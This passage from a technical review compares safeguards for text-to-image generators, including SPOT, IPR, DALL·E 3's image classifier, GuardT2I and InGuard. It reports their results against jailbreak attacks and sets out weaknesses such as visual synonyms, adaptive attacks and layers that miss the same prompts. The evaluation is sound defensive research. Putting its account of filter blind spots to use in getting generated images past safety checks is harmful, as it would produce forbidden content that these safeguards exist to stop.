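If a prompt's average risk is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.05, the distribution of images must shift by at least 0.55. A prompt below the threshold needs no change, which is the argument for rewriting selectively. The result gives only the minimum shift, and an actual rewrite may change the images far more than safety requires.

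### Ranking the candidates

Nobody can compute the ideal projection, because it would require many images from every possible prompt. SPOT therefore asks a language model for candidate rewrites and ranks them by

$$J(c, c') = d(c, c') + \alpha\,\max(0,\ \hat{u}(c') - \tau)$$

where $\hat{u}(c')$ is the language model's estimate of the risk from the text alone. A lower $J$ is better. In this formula, $\alpha$ sets the penalty for exceeding the threshold. Its default is 20, so each percentage point of excess risk costs as much as 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, of extra distance.

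The request for a gory battle can serve as an invented example again:

| Prompt | Distance | Estimated risk | $J$ at $\tau = 0.05$ | $J$ at $\tau = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original request | 0 | 0.70 | 13.0 | 12.0 |
| Knights clash far away | 0.40 | 0.08 | 1.0 | **0.4** |
| Knights parade at a festival | 0.90 | 0.04 | **0.9** | 0.9 |

The user gets the parade under the stricter threshold and the distant battle under the looser one. An operator can change $\tau$ without retraining anything, whereas changing the weight in POSI's reward would require retraining the model.

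By default, the search runs for up to three rounds with 16 candidates in each. The generator then makes one image from the winning prompt, and a vision-language model judges it. The judge has to answer A for safe or B for unsafe, and SPOT calculates the risk from the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ of those answers:

$$\hat{u} = \frac{p_B}{p_A + p_B}$$

The language model's text score uses the same formula. If the image's risk is at most $\tau$, SPOT returns the image. Otherwise it starts again from the user's original prompt. If it runs out of attempts, it returns the last image even though the judge rejected it.

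This design is weak against visual synonyms. If the language model rates the original prompt as safe, that prompt has $J = 0$, and no rewrite can score better. The judge may then reject the image, but the published algorithm doesn't pass the reason to the rewriter. The next attempt selects the original prompt again, so SPOT only generates another image from it with new random noise. IPR gives its rewriter the rejected image, which more directly addresses prompts that only look harmless.

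### Results for SPOT

SPOT's developers used three collections of unsafe prompts: CoProV2, I2P and Unsafe Diffusion. They tuned their settings only on CoProV2. The table gives the percentage of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged as inappropriate.

| Generator | Prompts | No safeguard | IPR | SPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CoProV2 | 51 | 8 | 4 |
| | I2P | 36 | 8 | 6 |
| | Unsafe Diffusion | 52 | 9 | 4 |
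| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CoProV2 | 51 | 8 | 5 |
| | I2P | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| | Unsafe Diffusion | 55 | 10 | 4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | CoProV2 | 49 | 9 | 3 |
| | I2P | 31 | 7 | 4 |
| | Unsafe Diffusion | 47 | 6 | 2 |

SPOT did best in every row, even when compared with several safeguards that the table leaves out. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, VALOR and POSI each still produced inappropriate images 15% to 19% of the time.

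The abstract of *SPOT* reports a reduction of 14.2% to 44.4% relative to strong competitors. The upper figure doesn't match the detailed results. On Unsafe Diffusion with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best competitor, IPR, was at 9% and SPOT was at 4%, a reduction of at least 47% even allowing for rounding. SPOT's lead over the best competitor was between one and five percentage points.

The fourth dataset consists of 3,000 harmless photo captions from the COCO collection. SPOT left 97.7% of them unchanged, compared with 92.4% for VALOR, 54.9% for IPR and 25.9% for POSI. The CLIP score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 33.4 both without a safeguard and with SPOT, but 30.1 with IPR. These captions describe everyday scenes, so they are an easy test. Harmless prompts about a battlefield museum or a surgical illustration would better test how often SPOT makes unnecessary changes.

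Such prompts will probably cause trouble. SPOT's instructions require every rewritten prompt to describe a bright and cheerful scene suitable for very young children, even when this destroys the original atmosphere. The image judge is likewise told to answer "unsafe" unless it is sure a toddler could see the picture. At the default threshold of 0.05, the judge accepted only 4.4% of the images made from unmodified CoProV2 prompts, although the detectors had passed about half.

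Under these rules, a request to show xenophobic graffiti in a multicultural neighbourhood can become a mural celebrating diversity, which is safe but nearly the opposite of the request. SPOT's developers measured fidelity only on the harmless captions, so its low rates on unsafe prompts may have come with a greater loss of the user's meaning than the results suggest. IPR's BLIP scores do show that loss.

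SPOT also only approximates a projection. A true projection would leave its own rewritten prompts unchanged, but when the developers ran SPOT on prompts it had already rewritten, only 78% stayed the same.

### Cost and the final image

The two systems differ in several ways that matter to an operator:

| | IPR | SPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the first image | The user's original prompt | The best prompt found by the search |
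| Average images per unsafe request | About 2.0 or 3.7, depending on the model | 1.78 |
| Judge | The same model that rewrites | A separate vision-language model |
| If no image is accepted | Returns the last image unjudged | Returns the last image despite its rejection |

IPR's first step can spare a request whose text looks worse than its image, but it also makes the generator draw every forbidden request at least once. SPOT generates fewer images because it does most of its searching in text. Its developers report an average of 0.38 seconds per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 1.93 seconds when the vision-language model also guided the search. They also found it 61% faster than IPR. They measured these times on a machine with eight H100 processors, so delays might be longer on an ordinary service.

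SPOT failed to find an acceptable image for 3.6% of prompts. An operator could withhold the images generated for these prompts. This might remove a good part of the remaining violations, though it is unclear how many of the withheld images would be forbidden ones.

### When the judge has the same blind spot

Checking the image helps most when the checker makes different mistakes from the rewriter. In IPR, one model does both jobs, so a hateful emblem it doesn't recognise can stay in the prompt and then pass the image check.

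SPOT uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct to write and score the candidates and SafeQwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge. Going by its name, the judge is probably a safety-trained variant of the first model. The extra training may have corrected some of the original model's mistakes, but probably not all of them. The judge also receives the text prompt as secondary evidence. If this is the cleaned-up version, it could make a borderline image seem more innocent.

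A simple calculation shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose each attempt gives a forbidden image with probability $b$, the judge accepts a forbidden image with probability $m$, and it accepts a harmless one with probability $h$. If the system keeps trying until the judge accepts something, the share of returned images that are forbidden is

$$\frac{bm}{bm + (1-b)h}$$

The following numbers are invented, with $h$ at 90%:

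| Who overlooks the forbidden element | $b$ | $m$ | Forbidden images returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| Only the judge | 20% | 100% | 22% |
| Only the rewriter | 80% | 10% | 31% |
| Both | 80% | 100% | 82% |

A judge with a complete blind spot is slightly worse than no judge, because it rejects some harmless images but no forbidden ones. The third row shows that even a good judge can't fully compensate for a rewriter that keeps producing bad prompts, since every retry is another chance for a mistake.

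In SPOT, the quality of the text rewriting still mattered a great deal, even with an image check behind it. When the developers kept the judge but replaced the language model with one of 0.5 billion parameters, 12% of the CoProV2 images were inappropriate, compared with 2% for a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family.

Neither paper measures how often the rewriter and the judge make the same mistake. The correlation of 0.75 between SPOT's text and image scores doesn't measure this, because two accurate models would also agree. A better test would be to have people label a sample of accepted images, then check whether the language model had also rated the prompts as safe for the images people labeled forbidden. Replacing the judge with an unrelated model would show how many of these shared mistakes come from the models' shared origin.

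### Tests against attacks

*SPOT* reports results on prompts from four existing attacks: MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell, SneakyPrompt and P4D. The share of inappropriate CoProV2 images rose from 4% to between 5% and 6%, and no category exceeded 7%. The published examples of these prompts are full of broken words and stray characters, so they are an easy test for a rewriter.

Jeon and colleagues applied IPR to jailbreak prompts on DALL·E 3 but present only examples and no success rate. The examples show that the method can work with a closed service, since it needs only the finished images.

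Neither paper describes an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew how SPOT works would look for prompts that seem safe to its language model, because the search leaves those unchanged and only the image judge remains as a check. Indirect descriptions are the obvious candidates, and the descriptions of copyrighted characters from He and colleagues would be a useful first test.

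## Safeguards that do not depend on the rewritten text

A forbidden request that gets past the rewriter in harmless wording will probably get past other text checks too. To stop it, a service needs safeguards that work on something other than the text, such as the encoded prompt, the unfinished image or the finished image.

### DALL·E 3's image classifier

In 2023, OpenAI built a classifier for DALL·E 3 that checked every finished image for sexual or suggestive content, which OpenAI calls "racy". The classifier fed the output of CLIP's unchanged image encoder into a small model that produced a score.

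The main difficulty was getting correctly labelled training images. OpenAI first labelled them by running a text moderation tool on the prompts that produced them, so a harmless picture counted as racy if the tool had flagged its prompt. Racy pictures from innocent-looking prompts presumably counted as safe, although those are the pictures for which an image classifier is most needed. OpenAI then corrected the labels with a Microsoft service that scores the image itself, and checked 1,024 images by hand to choose the threshold.

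The classifier also missed images in which only a small area was offensive. OpenAI therefore made training images by pasting a racy image over a random fifth of a harmless one. A classifier trained only on these could have learned to detect the pasting, so OpenAI also made versions with a harmless image pasted in the same place.

The table shows the effect of each change on 64 hard images, many with small offensive areas. The false alarms come from a separate test set.

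| Version of the classifier | Hard images detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Labels mostly from prompts | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Labels corrected from the images | 37.5% | 9.6% |
| More corrected data | 48.4% | 10.6% |
| Pasted images added | 64.1% | 10.4% |
| Three crops per image | 78.1% | 10.4% |

Correcting the labels helped most. The pasted images raised the number detected from 31 to 41, and checking three crops of each image instead of only a central one raised it to 50. The three crops covered more of a wide or tall picture, and the classifier kept the highest of their scores. Using three crops had added only one detection to the first version, so checking more of the picture seems to help only if the classifier can recognise small offensive areas.

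### Generating the image again

When the classifier flagged an image, DALL·E 3 could generate another from the same prompt, using the classifier to steer away from racy content, a technique called classifier guidance. At each denoising step, the system calculates which small change to the unfinished image would lower the classifier's score and makes that change. A negative prompt also steers the image away from unwanted content, but it has to describe that content in words.

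OpenAI meant this for harmless prompts, such as one for a picnic in a park, that occasionally produced suggestive pictures. The rate fell to 0.7% at launch on a set of prompts chosen to provoke such pictures. OpenAI doesn't give the earlier rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

OpenAI reports no test with disguised requests for sexual content. That would be a harder test, because the prompt would pull the image back towards that content at every step. The second attempt also relies on the same classifier as the first check, so it can't correct anything the classifier misses.

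### Adjusting the encoded prompt and the noise

The method by Peng and colleagues, prompt-noise optimization, lets the generator finish an image and then adjusts what went into it:

1. The generator makes an image and Q16 scores it.
2. If Q16 considers the image more likely safe than not, the process ends.
3. Otherwise, the system calculates how small changes to the encoded prompt and the random noise would affect the score. It adjusts both and generates a new image, up to 25 times.

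Formally, it looks for

$$\min_{c,\,\tau}\; L_{\text{toxic}}(x_0) + \lambda L_{\text{reg}}(\tau)$$

where $c$ is the encoded prompt, $\tau$ the noise and $x_0$ the finished image. $L_{\text{toxic}}$ is five times Q16's estimate of the probability that the image is inappropriate. $L_{\text{reg}}$ keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because image quality suffers otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

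The encoded prompt mainly determines what the picture shows, and the noise determines the details. On the 331 I2P prompts from the test of GPT-4o's rewriting, adjusting only the noise left 20% of images flagged by Q16. Adjusting only the encoded prompt left 3% flagged, but the CLIP score was just 20.8. Adjusting both left 1% flagged, with a CLIP score of 23.9.

Prompt-noise optimization also kept more of the request than rewriting did. GPT-4o's rewrites left 5% of images flagged, with a CLIP score of 18.3. Prompt-noise optimization with smaller adjustments left 6% flagged, with a score of 24.5. This is probably because it can change the encoded prompt by tiny amounts, whereas replacing even one word can change it considerably.

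The researchers also tried 50 violent attack prompts from Ring-A-Bell. Q16 flagged none of the resulting images, compared with 76% without protection. A panel of four vision-language models still classified 8% as inappropriate, down from 56%. This gap is unsurprising because the system generates images until Q16 accepts one. Because Q16 is poor at recognising nudity, Peng and colleagues also trained a replacement, which was 94% accurate on a test set for explicit content. An operator would have to choose the judge carefully, since the method corrects only what the judge recognises.

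The method adds no overhead if the first image passes. It finished within three rounds and 20 seconds for more than 60% of the I2P prompts, but on average it took about as long as generating ten images. It also nearly doubled the memory needed for FLUX, from 35 to 68 gigabytes. Like selective semantic masking for rendered text, it requires access to the generator's internals.

### Rewritten prompts as training data

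PromptSafe, by Jing and colleagues, uses a rewriter only to prepare training data. GPT-4o rewrote a collection of unsafe prompts, and the researchers kept the 572 pairs in which the new prompt was close in meaning to the old one and produced a safe image. From these pairs, they learned the numbers that PromptSafe adds to the encoded prompt. The main part of the training minimises the average of

$$\max\left(0,\ \|\tilde{\epsilon} - \epsilon_s\|^2 - \|\tilde{\epsilon} - \epsilon_m\|^2 + M\right)$$

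Here $\epsilon_m$ is the generator's noise estimate for the unsafe prompt, $\epsilon_s$ its estimate for the safe rewrite, and $\tilde{\epsilon}$ its estimate for the unsafe prompt with the learned numbers added. The expression reaches zero once $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is closer to $\epsilon_s$ than to $\epsilon_m$ by the margin $M$. The generator then treats the unsafe prompt much like the rewrite, although nobody has rewritten it. A second training term keeps the learned numbers from changing the results of safe prompts.

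On Stable Diffusion 1.4, PromptSafe reduced the average share of unsafe images across four categories from 38.2% to 2.4%, with no measurable delay. In *PromptGuard*'s test with the same four categories, POSI reduced it from 39.2% to 27.9%. The experiments were separate, but their starting rates were similar and both seem to have used the MHSC classifier to judge the images. PromptSafe had an advantage because MHSC apparently also helped select its training pairs. Even so, the gap is so large that rewritten prompts may well be more useful for training a safeguard than for sending to the generator.

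Jing and colleagues also tested 200 prompts from two jailbreak methods. The share of unsafe images fell from 13.8% to 1.3% for one and from 8.4% to 0.4% for the other. These attacks rarely worked even without protection, so the test was not very demanding. The learned numbers also depend on the text encoder and worked less well on generators that use a different one.

### Turning the encoded prompt back into words

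In *GuardT2I*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe a filter that translates the encoded prompt back into readable text. They trained a language model on 10 million image captions to reconstruct each caption from the text encoder's output. They left explicit captions in the data so the model would learn their vocabulary.

The reconstruction of an ordinary prompt closely matches the original. An attack prompt may look like gibberish, but if the text encoder places it near a forbidden subject, the reconstruction describes that subject in plain language. GuardT2I rejects a prompt if the reconstruction contains one of 25 listed words or differs too much from what the user typed. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* groups GuardT2I with POSI as a form of prompt transformation, but GuardT2I never sends the reconstructed text to the generator.

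The researchers set the threshold so that GuardT2I would reject 5% of normal prompts. The attack success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were:

| Prompts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 3.2% |
| P4D | 8.8% |
| SneakyPrompt | 9.9% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 10.2% |
| I2P, sexual | 26.4% |

I2P, the only collection in the table that people wrote by hand, had the highest rate. GuardT2I relies mainly on comparing the prompt with its reconstruction, and the two should differ little when the prompt is fluent. A request for "red liquid" would presumably be reconstructed as "red liquid" and pass. GuardT2I accepted a request for a fake news photo of a politician because the reconstruction was accurate and contained no listed word.

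GuardT2I would probably add little if it checked only rewritten prompts. A rewriter tends to replace odd strings with normal English, so GuardT2I's reconstruction would match the rewritten prompt. An operator would do better to run GuardT2I on the user's original wording, which might still contain signs of an attack. The check takes about 0.06 seconds and can run while the generator is working.

Yang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack with full knowledge of GuardT2I. It searched for prompts that would produce explicit images and pass the check, and they varied how much weight the search gave to passing. At the lowest weight, 33% of the prompts passed, and 36% of those produced explicit images. At the highest weight, 71% passed, but only 13% of those produced explicit images. The overall success rate never exceeded 16%, or 24% when the search ran twice as long.

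The two aims conflict because a prompt passes only if it resembles what its encoding means, so it can hide little. *SafeGuider* (2025), which describes another defence based on the text encoder's output, reports the same conflict. Changing the encoded prompt directly also got past that defence, but the researchers could not turn the result back into a valid prompt. Both teams adapted MMA-Diffusion, which searches for odd strings, so their results are weaker evidence about attackers who write ordinary descriptions.

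### Three stages inside the generator

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Alibaba, combines several of these ideas:

1. A small classifier reads the text encoder's output and grades the prompt for pornography, gore and five protected characters. The system blocks the worst prompts and leaves the harmless ones unchanged.
2. For prompts in between, the system edits the encoded prompt. It has a list of 34 unwanted concepts and weakens the parts of the encoding that point towards the relevant ones.
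3. About halfway through denoising, an image classifier checks an estimate of the finished picture and stops the process if it finds forbidden content.

The third stage works because these generators treat the unfinished image $x_t$ as a mixture of noise $x_0$ and the finished image $x_1$:

$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

At each step, the generator predicts the difference $v = x_1 - x_0$. Rearranging gives an estimate of the finished image:

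$$x_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v$$

The generator calculates $v$ anyway, so the estimate itself adds almost no computation. The early check was nearly as accurate as one on the finished image, and stopping there saved at least half of the denoising steps.

The team tested InGuard with 10,000 prompts on five open models, including Qwen-Image and a version of FLUX.2:

| Measure | No safeguard | Separate prompt and image classifiers | InGuard |
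|---|---|---|---|
| Safe results | 44.3–56.7% | 97.0–98.8% | 97.9–98.8% |
| Harmless requests blocked or altered | – | 9.3–10.6% | 2.6–4.5% |

InGuard was barely safer than the separate classifiers, so its main advantage is that it interferes less with harmless requests.

Blocked requests count as safe in these figures. On its own, the second stage made only 30% to 68% of the unsafe images safe, so InGuard relies heavily on blocking. The rate of interference also excludes prompts that look risky but produce a safe image. Such prompts are common, since the prompt classifier flagged 35% to 47% of all requests whose images were safe without any safeguard, so InGuard probably spoils more acceptable images than the table shows.

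*InGuard* acknowledges that adversarial rewriting, in which an attacker rewords a prompt to avoid detection, remains a weakness. The second stage relies on the prompt classifier's labels and a fixed list of concepts, so a description that avoids both may pass through unchanged. The image check in the third stage could still catch it, but the paper reports no test against attackers.

The results for protected characters don't cover this weakness either, because the prompts in that category name the character and the benchmark classifies a description of a lookalike as harmless.

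The same study ran older attack prompts on the five generators with no safeguards in place. MMA-Diffusion's prompts produced pornographic images 1% to 26% of the time, whereas Jing and colleagues found that 88% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 were unsafe. The two studies used different judges, but newer generators seem to resist many of these prompts even without a rewriter. Ring-A-Bell's prompts still worked 45% to 60% of the time.

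### How DALL·E 3's layers shared the work

OpenAI reported how several layers handled the same prompts in its tests with public figures, which companies rarely do. In the first test, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts that openly requested public figures. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from an early version of DALL·E 3 and in none of the images from the launch version.

The second test used 500 prompts from the trial. These asked for public figures less openly than GPT-4's prompts did. The last column below is calculated from OpenAI's figures.

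| Result | Share of all 500 prompts | Share of prompts that reached this stage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| The image component refused | 29.0% | 43.8% |
| The image showed a public figure | About 0.7% | 1.9% |
| The image was harmless | About 36.5% | 98.1% |

ChatGPT let through two thirds of the prompts, and the image component then blocked nearly half of those. The image component's safeguards included the image classifier, which probably caught some likenesses that were not evident from the text. It remains unknown how much the rewriter contributed to the harmless images.

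The image component received only the prompts that ChatGPT had let through, which may have been easier or harder to recognise than the rest. If it worked alone, it might therefore refuse more or less than 43.8% of prompts.

### When layers fail together

The benefit of several layers depends on whether they fail on the same prompts. For three layers, the share of forbidden requests that gets through is

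$$P(\text{all miss}) = P(A) \cdot P(B \mid A) \cdot P(C \mid A, B)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the chance that the second layer misses a request that the first has already missed, and $P(C \mid A, B)$ is the chance that the third misses one that both others have missed.

In this invented example, a prompt classifier misses 20% of forbidden requests, a rewriter misses 30% and an image classifier misses 10%.

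| How the failures are related | Calculation | Forbidden images that get through |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers fail independently | 20% × 30% × 10% | 0.6% |
| The rewriter fails whenever the prompt classifier does | 20% × 100% × 10% | 2% |
| Both text layers fail whenever the image classifier does | 10% × 100% × 100% | 10% |

In the second row, the rewriter stops nothing that the prompt classifier has missed, so the service would be equally safe without the rewriter. In the third row, neither text layer adds any protection beyond what the image classifier provides.

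The case in the second row is a realistic concern because both text layers have to predict the picture from the same words. If a visual synonym doesn't reveal what the generator will draw, a second model reading it has no more information than the first. The models may also have been trained on similar data, or come from the same family, as SPOT's rewriter and judge do. Attackers increase the overlap in what the layers miss, since they discard prompts that any layer stops and keep those that pass them all.

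Safeguards that check the encoded prompt are only partly independent of those that check its words. They can detect an odd string that means nothing to a human reader, but a natural description that seems harmless in words may also seem harmless once encoded. Image checks use different evidence, but their training labels can carry over mistakes from text checks, as probably happened with the first version of DALL·E 3's classifier.

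A mediocre layer that fails on different requests can therefore add more protection than a better one that fails on the same requests as the existing layers. Suppose the service in the second row replaced its rewriter with another image check that missed half of all forbidden images, independently of the other layers. The share that got through would fall from 2% to 1% (20% × 50% × 10%).

To find out how much its layers overlap, an operator would have to run all of them on every test prompt, even after one had refused it. OpenAI's published figures don't measure this overlap, because prompts that ChatGPT refused never reached the image stage.
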